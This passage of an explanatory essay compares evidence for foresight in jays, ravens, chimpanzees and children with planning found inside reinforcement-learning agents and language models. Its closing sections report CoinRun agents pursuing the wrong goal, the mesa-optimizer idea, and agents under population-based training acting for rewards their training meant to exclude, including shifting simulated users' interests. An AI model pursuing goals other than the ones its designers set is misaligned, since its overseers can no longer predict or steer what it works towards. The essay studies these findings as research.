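The team also disabled parts of the learner to see what each contributed. When they fixed the caching weights, the learner did worse only on the planning experiments. Removing its memory of stored food also made it do worse on the memory experiments, and removing hunger made it do worse on the satiety experiments. This suggests that each part does what the modellers designed it to do, though other mechanisms might do the same.

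A more serious weakness is that the researchers fitted the models separately to almost every experiment. Each model describes its birds with between 8 and 45 traits, such as how fast they digest food, and has two adjustable numbers for each trait. One of Raby's experiments supplied only five measured results. Many traits concern foods or situations that a given experiment doesn't involve, but the models still have a lot of freedom to fit the results. When the researchers tried to fit all the experiments with one set of numbers, the models could not capture the large differences between experiments, which the researchers suspect come from seasonal or other unmeasured effects. The models can therefore reproduce the jays' behavior in most experiments using some plausible population of simulated birds, but no single population accounts for all the experiments.

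### What a sufficient model proves

If a learner without foresight produces the same results as the animals, those results can't prove that the animals have foresight. Several researchers have claimed such proof. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, a 2025 overview, maintains that an animal needs to represent different possible futures to pass the tool-saving test. Lind's model is a counterexample, at least for the versions of the test that he simulated.

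The animals may still have foresight even though a learning model can reproduce their results without it. Lind concludes only that associative learning cannot be ruled out as a complete explanation, although Stockholm University announced that his study "rejects the idea" that ravens and great apes have human-like planning capacities.

The devaluation experiments with rats show why this difference matters. They found that moderately trained rats represented the food they were pressing a lever to get. A model-free learner can reproduce the rats' behaviour during training without representing the food, so a researcher who had seen only the training might have wrongly concluded that the rats were acting from habit.

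Probability theory gives the same answer. The odds of one explanation against another after an experiment are

odds after = odds before × (probability of the results under the first ÷ probability of the results under the second)

If two explanations make the results equally probable, the results don't change the odds between them. Brea, Clayton and Gerstner's learner and their planning model performed about equally well overall, so the 28 experiments provide little reason to favor either explanation more than before. Researchers can continue to consider foresight in birds likely or unlikely, but they need other evidence to support either view.

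People often prefer the learning model because it seems simpler. It is simpler in that it doesn't search through possible futures, but the version for jays needs several hunger levels, a seven-layer memory and an inborn rule about hungry places. The argument from simplicity is stronger for the tool experiments, because Lind explains most of the pattern with two short equations and a choice rule.

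### Replies and further tests

In 2019, Christoph Hoerl and Teresa McCormack proposed that animals have only a system that keeps their picture of the present up to date, while human adults can also represent other times. Osvath and Kabadayi, who defend animal foresight, replied in *A theory stuck in evolutionary and historical time* (2019) that they doubted there were two such systems. They also objected that the proposal misdescribed their raven study. This is a fair challenge to the two-system proposal, but Lind claims that a particular learning process would produce the ravens' choices, and that could be true however many systems a raven has.

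Other defenders point to newer experiments that are harder for such models to explain. Gruber and colleagues gave New Caledonian crows a stick, which they could use to pull a stone from a tube, and then use the stone to get food from a platform. Another tube held a second stick, which was no help. In the reverse version, the birds started with a stone and needed a stick. The birds could not see one part of the problem from another, so the sight of the next object could not lead them from step to step. *Macphail’s Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, a 2020 review of research on birds, concludes that the crows planned up to three steps ahead.

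That result is difficult for a learner that responds only to what is in front of it. A learner with a memory for places might do better, but only simulating the experiment could show how much better. The crows also wanted the food at the time and could get it as soon as they finished, so the result is better evidence of short-range planning than of preparation for a later need.

Brea, Clayton and Gerstner used their two jay models to design an experiment that should distinguish between the models, and they expect a moderate number of birds to be enough. The models' equations suggest that their predictions could differ when the order of events matters. The learner has a single weight for each food and feature of a hiding place, and this weight doesn't depend on the order of events, whereas the planning model compares recent events with earlier sequences.

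Suppose experimenters always emptied tray A if tray B had appeared before it, and never did so if tray C had. The learner would settle on a middling preference for A, while the planning model could avoid A after B and still choose it after C. If birds behaved like the planning model, this particular learner could not explain their behavior. A more flexible learner still could, by treating "A after B" and "A after C" as different stimuli.

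For the tool experiments, Lind recommends testing animals without further rewards, as researchers do in devaluation experiments. A raven could first learn to use the stone to get food from the box. Then, with the stone and box out of sight, the experimenters could give it the same food followed by a drug that causes nausea, until it avoided the food. They could then offer it the tray an hour before the box was due to return. In Lind's model, taking the stone would be worth as much as before, because the bird would have no new experience with it. A raven that had been choosing the stone to get the food would now leave it on the tray.

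## Chimpanzees outside trained tasks, and what language and culture add

Past reward could explain why the apes in the tool experiments kept their tools, because people had trained them to use those tools to get food. Observing untrained apes avoids this problem. The best-known case is Santino, a male chimpanzee at Furuvik Zoo in Sweden who collected stones in the morning and threw them at visitors later in the day.

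### Santino's stones

Osvath (2009), in *Spontaneous planning for future stone throwing by a male chimpanzee*, first described Santino's habit of stockpiling stones. Osvath and Karvonen (2012), in *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee*, retell the story with new observations. In 1997, after several days of unusually heavy throwing, keepers found five piles of stones on the shore of his island, facing the visitors' area. A keeper then hid in the mornings and saw him take stones from the moat and pile them up. The next year he also began adding pieces he broke off the island's concrete surface. According to HealthDay's *Thinking Man's Chimp Shows 1st Animal Planning* (2009), he spent two hours collecting before the zoo opened.

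Santino was calm when he collected the stones and agitated when he threw them. If he didn't want to throw anything when he collected them at eight in the morning, he was preparing for a desire he didn't yet have, which would contradict the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis.

But nobody saw how the habit began. Valérie Dufour, who had run the experiment in which chimpanzees failed to keep tokens, raised this objection in an email quoted in Ghose's *Plotting chimps?*. She suggested that Santino might at first have grabbed the nearest stone, then gradually learned to pile stones on the visitors' side. If he found the visitors' reaction rewarding, each successful throw would have strengthened whatever he had done beforehand. His calm doesn't rule this out, since an animal can carry out a habit calmly.

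Osvath and Karvonen accept that there is no record of the first piles. They reply that association alone can't easily explain the long intervals or the missiles made of concrete, and cite the experiments with pipes, hoses and tokens as evidence that chimpanzees do more than associate. Those experiments are also disputed, so they don't help the reply much.

In 2010 the researchers began watching on the day the season's first visitors arrived. At first Santino made a typical male display, walking upright with his hair on end and calling, and each time the guide moved the group back before he could throw. When the group returned about three hours later, he strolled towards it with two pieces of concrete in his hand, stopped to pick an apple out of the water, took a bite, and threw when he was within range.

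The next day he displayed twice more, and the group of visitors backed away both times. After they left, he fetched a heap of hay from indoors, put it eight metres from the visitors' area and placed projectiles under it. When the group came back an hour later, he was sitting beside the hay, and he threw without any display. Neither the researchers nor the keepers had seen a hay pile on the island before.

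The researchers recovered 46 unthrown projectiles over the season, 35 of them under hay, behind logs or behind a rock. Santino displayed before seven of his eight throws or attempted throws with visible projectiles, but before none of the eight with hidden ones.

The first hay heap is the most important observation because no throw from a hiding place had yet succeeded, so reward could not have taught the chimpanzee to hide things. Reward could have taught him after the first success, so the 35 hidden projectiles are weaker evidence than they seem. The case for foresight therefore depends mostly on what one chimpanzee did on one occasion with hay, which he already carried outside to rest on.

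He also hid the stones just after a group had escaped him, when he may still have wanted to throw and so may not have been calm. He was calm when he collected stones in the morning, but nobody recorded how that behaviour started, as they did with the hay heap. Nobody could repeat the observations the following year, because Santino hurt his hip and then showed no interest in throwing, even after it healed.

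### Tools carried to termite nests

Wild chimpanzees provide many more cases. In *Planning abilities of wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) in tool-using contexts*, Musgrave, Koni and colleagues (2023) studied how chimpanzees in the Goualougo Triangle, a forest in the Republic of Congo, got their tools. For the tools used on termites, the researchers relied on about 25 hours of film from cameras at the nests.

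At an underground nest, a chimpanzee pushes a stout puncturing stick into the soil to make a tunnel, then fishes for termites with a thin plant stem. At a nest above ground, it needs only the stem, though it may first clear a hole with a twig. The table shows how many tools the chimpanzees brought with them, out of all the tools whose origin was clear.

| Tool | Adults (15 and over) | Subadults (10–15) | Juveniles (5–10) | Infants (under 5) |
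|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing stem | 120 of 143 | 40 of 45 | 28 of 46 | 0 of 3 |
| Puncturing stick | 4 of 21 | 4 of 17 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Clearing twig | 0 of 16 | none seen | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Club for beehives | 4 of 6 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 7 | none seen |

We would expect these differences if the chimpanzees were planning. Fishing stems are fragile, and the chimpanzees make nearly all of them from one or two kinds of herb, so it makes sense to bring one. Puncturing sticks last for weeks or months and often lie at the nest already, and twigs grow everywhere, so there is less need to bring either. On seven occasions a chimpanzee brought a puncturing stick and a fishing stem together, always to an underground nest. No chimpanzee brought a puncturing stick to a nest above ground.

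They are also what we would expect of an animal that had learned from experience which tools were worth carrying. It is hard to distinguish the two explanations from the films, because a camera at a nest doesn't show where the chimpanzee picked the stem or whether it had already seen the nest. Suitable herbs grew within 20 metres of 33 of the 37 nests surveyed. The cameras also missed any chimpanzee that picked a stem and never reached a nest, so the films don't show how often chimpanzees carry stems just in case.

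Musgrave and colleagues think the chimpanzees usually set out for a particular nest. They note that chimpanzees often visit several nests in a day, each out of sight of the others. But they classify the behaviour as, at a minimum, planning for a current need such as hunger, which the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis allows.

The age difference has the same two possible explanations. Adults and subadults brought 85% of their fishing stems with them, while juveniles brought 61%. Foresight may develop as chimpanzees grow up, or older chimpanzees may have had more years of practice.

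### A reward that may fall from either of two exits

People often prepare for several possible futures at once, for example by packing both sunglasses and an umbrella. In 2016 Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf devised a simple test of this ability. An experimenter drops a reward into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, and the reward may come out of either exit. A child or an ape can be sure of catching it by covering both exits, one with each hand.

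*Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* (Hope, Dittakul and colleagues, 2025) summarises the finding that four-year-olds covered both exits immediately and kept doing so, whereas two-year-olds and great apes covered one. *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?* (Redshaw and Suddendorf, 2024) reports that five of 14 apes and monkeys across this study and two later ones covered both exits at some point, but all five then went back to covering one.

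Animals that cover only one exit may still be able to imagine two outcomes. Covering both exits catches the reward every time and covering one catches it half the time, so plain learning from reward should also eventually favour covering both. Hope and colleagues gave the test to twelve elephants, most of which had around 180 solo trials. An elephant can cover both exits by curling its trunk. One, Nammei, did so on 89 of 299 solo trials, but none of the others did so more than eight times alone. If an animal doesn't learn such a useful act from reward over so many trials, the act may be hard for it to discover or perform, regardless of what it can foresee.

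Lambert and Osvath (2018), in *Comparing chimpanzees' preparatory responses to known and unknown future outcomes*, tested this possibility with two separate tubes. According to Redshaw and Suddendorf's figures, chimpanzees covered both tubes on only 24% of trials when a reward was certain to fall from each, so the action itself is evidently difficult for them. But when a single reward might fall from either tube, they covered both on just 3% of trials. Three chimpanzees eventually learned to cover both tubes almost every time when two rewards were coming, but did so on only 17% to 58% of trials when one reward was coming and they couldn't know which tube it would fall from.

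*Chimpanzees prepare for alternative possible outcomes* (Engelmann, Völter and colleagues, 2023) tested an easier action with fifteen chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. Each chimpanzee had two pieces of food on platforms that could tip. A person dropped a stone through a tube, and if it hit a platform that the chimpanzee wasn't holding, the food rolled away to the person. The chimpanzees had already learned to hold both platforms steady. They held both on 49% of trials with a straight tube, which could drop the stone on only one platform, and on 73% with a forked tube, which could drop it on either.

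Redshaw and Suddendorf's first main objection is that the chimpanzees held both platforms half the time even when only one was in danger, so holding both needn't reflect reasoning about possibilities. Their second is that the forked tube had an exit above each piece of food, which may simply have drawn attention to both pieces. They also report that on the first trial seven chimpanzees held both platforms under the straight tube and eight under the forked one. Engelmann and colleagues found no sign of improvement over the trials, but the small first-trial difference still makes the effect less convincing.

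Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2024) accept in *Invited Reply* that the second exit could have drawn attention to both platforms. They point to an earlier experiment without this flaw in which chimpanzees also did well, and to another, with cups, in which the chimpanzees did not do well. They propose that the two sides design the next tests together and agree in advance how to interpret the results.

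Even a clear success here would show only that a chimpanzee can represent two outcomes of an event a few seconds away. That ability is useful for planning, but the result would provide little evidence about how far ahead the chimpanzee looks.

### Skills that chimpanzees get from others

Ape foresight may be limited because apes have no language, or because they have too little culture, meaning knowledge and skills that individuals learn from one another. These explanations are easy to confuse because people have both language and culture. Chimpanzees have no language but do learn from each other, so we can't infer from a wild chimpanzee's behaviour what it could do without learning from others.

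The clearest evidence comes from van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*. They put a food dispenser in the enclosures of two groups, 66 chimpanzees in all, at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball into a hole in the drawer and push the drawer shut. About 75 balls were always nearby. In three months no chimpanzee worked the dispenser as intended, although each group once broke off the lid and took the peanuts.

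Van Leeuwen and colleagues then trained one female in each group, which took six to eight days. Over the following 39 two-hour sessions, 14 other chimpanzees learned the skill. Each had watched a successful chimpanzee from close by at least nine times, and a statistical analysis favoured learning from others over learning alone. Watching was not always enough, as one chimpanzee, Renate, saw 406 successes without ever managing one.

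This experiment suggests that future-oriented behaviour could also come from copying others, though it doesn't test foresight, since the peanuts came as soon as the drawer closed. A young chimpanzee that sees its mother arrive at termite nests with a stem in her mouth may start carrying stems too, without working out why they will be needed. The habit's usefulness would then reflect what earlier chimpanzees had discovered, much as some researchers suspect that AI systems' plans reflect the people they imitate.

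There are signs that this happens in the wild. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* reports that tools pass from skilled chimpanzees to novices five to eight times as often at Goualougo as at Gombe in Tanzania, where termite fishing is simpler. In Musgrave's films, juveniles got 8 of their 46 fishing stems from another chimpanzee, while older animals got 3 of 188. Kuta (2026), in *Cameras Capture Adult Chimpanzees Passing Tools—and Know-How—to Their Young*, describes new footage from Senegal in which chimpanzees show youngsters how to fish for ants with sticks and smash baobab fruit on rocks.

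Researchers disagree about how much chimpanzees need such help to learn tool use. Van Leeuwen and colleagues describe a field experiment in which wild chimpanzees had nuts and stones for more than a year but never learned to crack the nuts, though some neighbouring groups do so regularly. But *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* cites a captive group that saw no demonstrations and still found all but two of the methods for getting at some food. Scimex's *Chimpanzees need teachers to learn tool-use* suggests that captive apes may succeed because they watch people use tools. Povinelli (2020), in *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?*, adds that close study has undermined some confident assumptions about what young wild chimpanzees learn from their mothers.

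The apes in Leipzig and at Furuvik had more human help than any wild chimpanzee, so their results are evidence only about animals that lack language but have had teachers.

### Children, language and the future

Children start to pass tests of foresight at about the age they become fluent speakers. Most four-year-olds pass the test with the locked box and four keys, although some may do so by association. Redshaw and Suddendorf put success on the forked tube between the ages of three and five, and children from three cultures succeeded in one of their studies. Musgrave and colleagues cite a view that robust thinking about the future develops only after the age of four or five.

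Providing for a need that differs from the present one seems to develop later still. In 2006 the psychologists Cristina Atance and Andrew Meltzoff gave salty pretzels to some children aged three to five, then asked all the children what they would like the next day. Most of those who hadn't eaten pretzels chose pretzels, but those the pretzels had made thirsty tended to choose water. If the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis marks a line between humans and other animals, it puts many preschool children on the same side as the animals. Adults can have this difficulty too. Musgrave and colleagues mention an experiment in which people with the best memory for small details of past events had more trouble setting aside their present state when planning.

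The timing makes a link with language plausible. A sentence such as "tomorrow you'll be thirsty" lets a child consider a state that nothing in the room suggests, and words like "or" and "might" could help them keep two outcomes in mind. But self-control and memory also improve between three and five, and children are taught a great deal in those years. Verbal tests may also exaggerate the connection, since a child who misunderstands the question will fail even if they have the foresight being tested.

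Children show signs of thinking about possibilities at younger ages when the tests are less demanding. Engelmann and colleagues cite work in which toddlers of 18 to 30 months identified several possible causes of one event, and three-year-olds preferred a container certain to give them what they wanted over one that only might. So at least a simple form of this ability comes before fluent speech.

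Some researchers claim more specifically that apes without language have no concept of certainty. The evidence comes from a task with two pairs of cups, each pair containing one piece of food. The ape sees inside one cup and then chooses among the other three. If the cup was empty, its partner must contain food, so the ape should choose it. If the cup held food, its partner must be empty, so the ape should switch to the other pair. An ape choosing at random would switch two times in three.

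*Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task* reports that an earlier group of chimpanzees switched to the other pair of cups on 52% of trials after seeing an empty cup and 85% after seeing food. They used the information, but they still chose the wrong pair about half the time after seeing an empty cup, when the food's location was certain. In the newer experiment, which tested several kinds of ape, the rates were 60% and 69%, a much smaller difference. The results fit the idea that apes adjust their expectations without treating anything as certain. They don't show that language would change this, because inattention would produce the same errors.

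Kanzi, a bonobo who died in 2025, had learned to communicate with symbols that stood for words, so tests of him might help to settle the question. Bastos and Krupenye, in *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, found that he could keep track of imaginary juice that a person pretended to pour. Foresight also requires an animal to represent something that isn't there. But the psychologist Paul Harris cautions in Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend* that following a person's pretence falls far short of inventing one, as two-year-olds do. Kanzi had also grown up among people, so we can't tell from his success whether the symbols or the upbringing made the difference. Mongabay's *A bonobo named Kanzi could play pretend, challenging ideas about animal imaginations* (2026) reports that researchers hope to test apes that had neither symbol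 training nor a human upbringing.

Deaf children could provide a better comparison. Many have hearing parents and aren't exposed to a full sign language until well after infancy, although they grow up in a human culture. These children should do worse than others of the same age on nonverbal foresight tests if language itself makes foresight possible, but about as well if other kinds of cultural learning are enough.

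### Two accounts of what culture supplies

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that people get some of their ways of thinking, as well as knowledge, from culture. For example, children who learn to read acquire a new mental skill that changes how their brains process print, even though writing is too recent for humans to have evolved a reading instinct. Heyes thinks that imitation, understanding other minds and language also develop largely through contact with other people. In her account, genes provide a more modest starting point, including a friendlier temperament, more attention to other people, and stronger general powers of learning and memory.

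Her account extends naturally to foresight, though it isn't one of her main examples. Parents ask children what they will need tomorrow, pack bags with them and tell them stories about people who failed to prepare. Children might learn from this how to imagine a future need and act on it. If so, an intelligent animal raised without culture would be good at learning from reward and might anticipate what was about to happen, but it would not develop deliberate planning for distant needs, even with a larger brain. A human child raised without culture would not develop it either.

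Magnus Enquist, Stefano Ghirlanda and Johan Lind, who built the learning model of the ape and raven experiments, argue in *The Human Evolutionary Transition* (2023) that the main difference between humans and other animals is memory for sequences. In their account, other animals remember the order of events poorly and rely on associative learning and inborn tendencies. Humans can remember sequences accurately, which lets them mentally recombine remembered steps and predict where a new series of actions would lead. On this view, the same ability underlies planning, language and learning long procedures from other people.

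This account predicts that an animal with an ordinary animal memory would not acquire foresight even if people raised it, as they did Kanzi. It also predicts that an animal with a human-like memory for sequences but no culture could make some plans but would struggle to find useful ones. With ten possible acts at each step, there are 100,000 sequences of five steps, and an animal could try few of them in its lifetime, so it helps to have a culture that hands down sequences that work.

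The two accounts therefore disagree most about a clever animal with an excellent memory that grows up alone. Enquist and his colleagues would expect it to make short plans of its own, while Heyes's account, extended to foresight, implies that it would not. No such animal is available, but some of the bird experiments are relevant. Nobody taught Raby's jays to provide for breakfast, and New Caledonian crows solved problems of several steps whose parts they couldn't see at the same time. If those birds looked ahead, some foresight needs neither human culture nor a human memory, and both accounts would have to be limited to the longer, more deliberate planning that people do.

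## Agents trained by reward alone

Researchers can't raise a jay without its inherited tendencies, and the apes in the tool experiments had spent years among people. A computer program can start without either advantage. The agents below are neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units, and training strengthened whatever connections led to reward. They have no language and had no behaviour to copy. Researchers can also read and alter what goes on inside them.

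### Foraging in ForageWorld

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) put agents in ForageWorld, a simulated world modelled on animal foraging. The world is a grid of 96 by 96 squares, and the agent sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it. Food comes from cows that live in scattered patches. Eating depletes a patch, so the agent has to leave and come back later. It must also drink from lakes, avoid predators and sleep to recover its energy. A life can last thousands of steps, and an agent that dies starts again in an arena with a different layout.

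At each step, the agent receives a reward of 0.5 if its health, food, water and energy are all above half, and 0.2 less for each one below half. The discount factor is 0.99, which gives a horizon of about 100 steps. Trained agents ate about once every 95 steps, so the next meal usually fell within that horizon.

The agents are model-free and were given no map. Their memory is a set of 512 numbers, called the hidden state, which the network updates at every step. Trained agents began each life by walking in loops out from their starting point, covering new ground each time. Later they mostly went straight from one known patch to another. Across 7,978 choices of a patch to revisit, they favoured patches they had visited recently and where they had seen many cows, and tended to avoid patches where they had met predators. Agents without a memory got stuck in small loops and died much sooner.

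This is good evidence of memory but weaker evidence of foresight, because an agent could head for the remembered patch with the highest value without representing its arrival there. The model-free agent in the three rooms headed for food without representing its arrival either.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues therefore fitted a simple formula that takes the 512 numbers in the agent's hidden state at one moment and estimates where the agent will be a given number of steps later. They used the first three quarters of each life to fit the formula and the last quarter to test it. Its estimates were better than chance for up to 50 to 100 steps ahead. In a later article with the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) write that the agents plan their visits up to hundreds of steps ahead, which is further than the formula could predict.

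The result depended on a second training objective. Besides earning reward, the network had to report its current position relative to where it had started. When the researchers removed this objective, their estimates of future positions were no better than chance, and the agents did worse in large arenas, though they still did well in small ones. So the agents whose future positions could be read from the network were not, strictly speaking, trained by reward alone. Removing 90% of the network's connections, by contrast, made future positions somewhat easier to read and did not harm performance.

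The information about future positions that can be read from the agent's network probably isn't a plan. An agent near the eastern edge of the arena will probably be further west fifty steps later, so a network that records only the agent's current position also holds some information about its future position. The units most informative about future positions differed from those most informative about past positions, especially over longer intervals, which suggests that the network records more than current position. But a record of the agent's current direction could produce the same difference.

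Foresight also requires that the representation affect the agent's choice. The researchers only read the hidden state. To test for an effect, they would have had to change it and see whether the agent went somewhere else. Research on a simpler world has included this test.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there. One wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, even if the consequences may not appear until dozens of moves later.

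In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues designed a model-free network that became very good at Sokoban. It solved more puzzles when it had to stand still for a few steps before its first move. It may have used the extra steps to plan, but learned habits might produce the same pattern. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked for plans inside a network of this design.

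The agent played on an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes. It received a reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for solving the puzzle, and lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. An episode ended when it solved the puzzle or after about 120 steps. After 250 million training steps, the agent solved 97.3% of puzzles it had never seen.

Bush and colleagues first guessed how an agent might represent a plan. For each square, the agent could represent whether it will push a box off that square later in the episode, and in which direction. It could also represent whether it will step onto the square, and from which side. The researchers then trained probes, which are simple formulas, to predict these facts from the network's internal numbers.

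The probes predicted the direction of box pushes well, scoring about 0.93 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Probes given the same small patch of the board, instead of the network's numbers for it, scored only about 0.41, so the information came mostly from the network's own processing. Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores a list of its next ten moves. Probes for such a list did little better than probes given only the board, so the plan seems to be more like a map with arrows on it.

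The arrows changed as the network worked, with routes growing forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they met. In one puzzle, the first route led a box down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the agent's way to another box. Within a few rounds of computation, the network replaced that route with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the map predicted its later actions more accurately.

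The researchers then changed the map. They built 200 puzzles in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers added the pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar strength.

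| Layer of the network changed | Long walk, planned change | Long walk, random change | Long push, planned change | Long push, random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| Second | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| Third | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The researchers specified only the first step of the detour, and the agent produced the rest. In the examples they show, the whole map changed to follow the long route before the agent had walked it. This is strong evidence that the agent uses the map to choose its actions.

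### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied the same design at about the same time but on harder puzzles, with probes partly modelled on those of Bush and colleagues. They could read the direction of box pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Changing a planned push changed what the agent did in 49% of cases, or 83% when they tried all three other directions and counted a success if any worked. In many of the failures, the new push would have left a box stuck, and the agent avoided it.

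The agent also sometimes walks in circles before it commits to a plan, even though each step reduces its reward by 0.1 in this version of the game. Its internal plan changed 60% faster during the circles than at other times, and extra time helps it most on puzzles that an early push can make unsolvable. The agent had learned to accept the step penalty in exchange for time to plan, although it was not rewarded for planning itself.

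A follow-up paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains much of the mechanism. It found that the network's state consists of 96 grids laid over the board, 59 of which store the plan. A high number on a square of a "right" grid means that when a box reaches that square, the agent will push it right. Fixed connections between the grids extend each route one square at a time. Walls produce negative numbers, which travel back along a route and erase it, leaving room for another. When two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

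Erasing what the 59 grids had stored from earlier steps cut the number of solved puzzles by 58%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by about 11%. Four more separately trained networks had the same mechanism. Making the route-extending connections 1.4 times as strong enabled an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 puzzle.

The 2024 study had concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not compare several plans and pick the best, because the researchers found no score attached to each plan. The competition between routes partly supplies this comparison, but it is crude because a route's strength does not fall with its length, even though the reward penalises every step. The agent usually takes the shorter route because it connects box and target sooner and then suppresses its rival. Knowing this, the researchers were able to make the agent take the longer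 of two routes.

Researchers have described the network as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that uses its own reasoning to pursue a goal. The term comes from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who worried that such a system's goal might differ from the one its designers rewarded. This network's goal differs from the rewarded one only in how it treats the length of a route.

### Comparison with the animals

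Researchers found a representation of future events in the Sokoban agent, and when they changed it, the agent made a different choice. This meets the definition of foresight applied to animals, and the agent acquired this ability without language, culture or an inherited rule about boxes. No experiment on jays, apes or ravens offers evidence of this kind, because those researchers had only behavioural evidence.

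The test puzzles were also new to the agent, so it could not have been rewarded for those routes before. The test was similar in this way for Raby's jays, which could bury whole nuts on only one evening. But the jays had six days to learn about their rooms, whereas the agent's 250 million training steps would take nearly eight years at one per second. Training on that scale can build planning machinery from scratch, but we can infer little from it about what a bird could learn in a week.

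The result also changes what we can conclude from the learning models of Lind and of Brea and his colleagues. "Model-free" describes how an agent is trained, not necessarily how the trained agent works. In Lind's model it describes both, because training only adjusts a short list of stored values. In a large network, training by reward could produce a more elaborate mechanism.

*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) had already found behavioural signs of this in a task from neuroscience. In the task, a first choice usually leads to one place and occasionally to another, and a reward may follow. If a choice leads to the less likely place and is rewarded, a simple model-free learner repeats the choice, while a model-based learner switches to the option that usually leads to that place. A network with memory, trained by a model-free method, behaved like the model-based learner. So an animal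 that learned everything it knows from reward might still plan.

It is less clear how widely this applies. Sokoban suits this network unusually well because the network's internal grids match the squares of the board and the whole puzzle is always in view. Bush and colleagues found similar plans in networks with other designs, including a common general-purpose type. Their preliminary results suggest that in a small version of Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the agent, the agent maps only about the next 16 steps. They say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

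### Beyond the episode, and after the reward changes

The Sokoban plans are long compared with the horizon set by the discount factor, which is roughly 33 steps for Bush's agent (γ = 0.97). But the reward of 10 for finishing a puzzle is still worth about 2.2 from fifty steps away, more than twice the reward for putting a box on a target now. Training therefore favours an agent that avoids easy pushes that would make the puzzle unsolvable. Rewards after the puzzle ends don't count, and the plans that researchers have read from the network concern only the current puzzle.

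If the designers of the Sokoban agent stopped rewarding solved puzzles and did no further training, the agent would go on planning routes and pushing boxes as before, because its only input is the board. In a devaluation test, this behaviour would count as a habit. The agent has foresight about how to reach an outcome, but its training fixed which outcome it works towards.

A fairer test would let the agent learn that the outcome has lost its value. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes training an agent to earn an outcome, then either setting the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase or telling the agent that the outcome is worthless. The paper cautions that behaviour alone would settle little, because an agent can solve such a simple task in many ways.

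Other experiments move the reward without changing it. CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end. This failure can be hard to see from the success rate alone. In *CoinRun* (2023), which repeated the experiment, the agent still got the coin on 59% of levels, but a baseline agent got it on 56%. More varied training helps. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level learned to collect them anywhere.

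Training rewarded reaching the coin and reaching the end equally, so it could not determine which the agents would pursue. The agents may not have had a goal at all, since a habit of running right would produce the same behavior. To find out, someone would have to study CoinRun agents the way Bush and colleagues studied Sokoban agents.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports the most direct test of whether agents act for rewards that their training ignores. The agent plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating reduces its reward now but increases its reward on the next step. The researchers set the discount factor, γ, to 0 so that only the present reward should count. An agent that learns as intended therefore never cooperates.

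Simple learners mostly behaved as intended, but agents often cooperated when the researchers added population-based training, which trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. This procedure compares agents only after a number of steps, when cooperators have already benefited from their own earlier moves, so it copies them. Q-learning, a common model-free method, also sometimes led to cooperation. The effect disappeared when the researchers moved agents between copies of the game at every step, so that each agent's sacrifice benefited another. The same remedy did not work well in a simulation of a news service, where population-based training had led programs to shift their users' interests faster.

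A designer who sets a short horizon may therefore get behaviour that serves a longer one, if some other part of the training process selects for it. The cooperating agents needn't have represented the next step, just as *E. coli* can prepare for maltose without representing it. Their behaviour was future-oriented because selection favoured it, and Krueger and colleagues did not examine the agents' internals for representations of the future.

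## Where language models get their planning

The Sokoban agent learned to plan from reward alone. A language model first learns to predict human text, which is full of people's plans, and is then trained with reward, so any ability it has to plan may have come from either stage.

Training a language model to imitate text by predicting the next token can favour looking ahead, even though each token is scored separately and the model isn't rewarded for the finished text. When the model predicts a token, it can reuse what its network worked out at earlier tokens, and training adjusts that earlier work to make the later predictions better. For example, someone writing a rhyming couplet often has the rhyme in mind before starting the second line, so a model that guesses the rhyme at that point will predict the words leading up to it more accurately.

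### Choosing the rhyme first

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, did this. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that tend to stand for a recognisable idea, such as a particular word.

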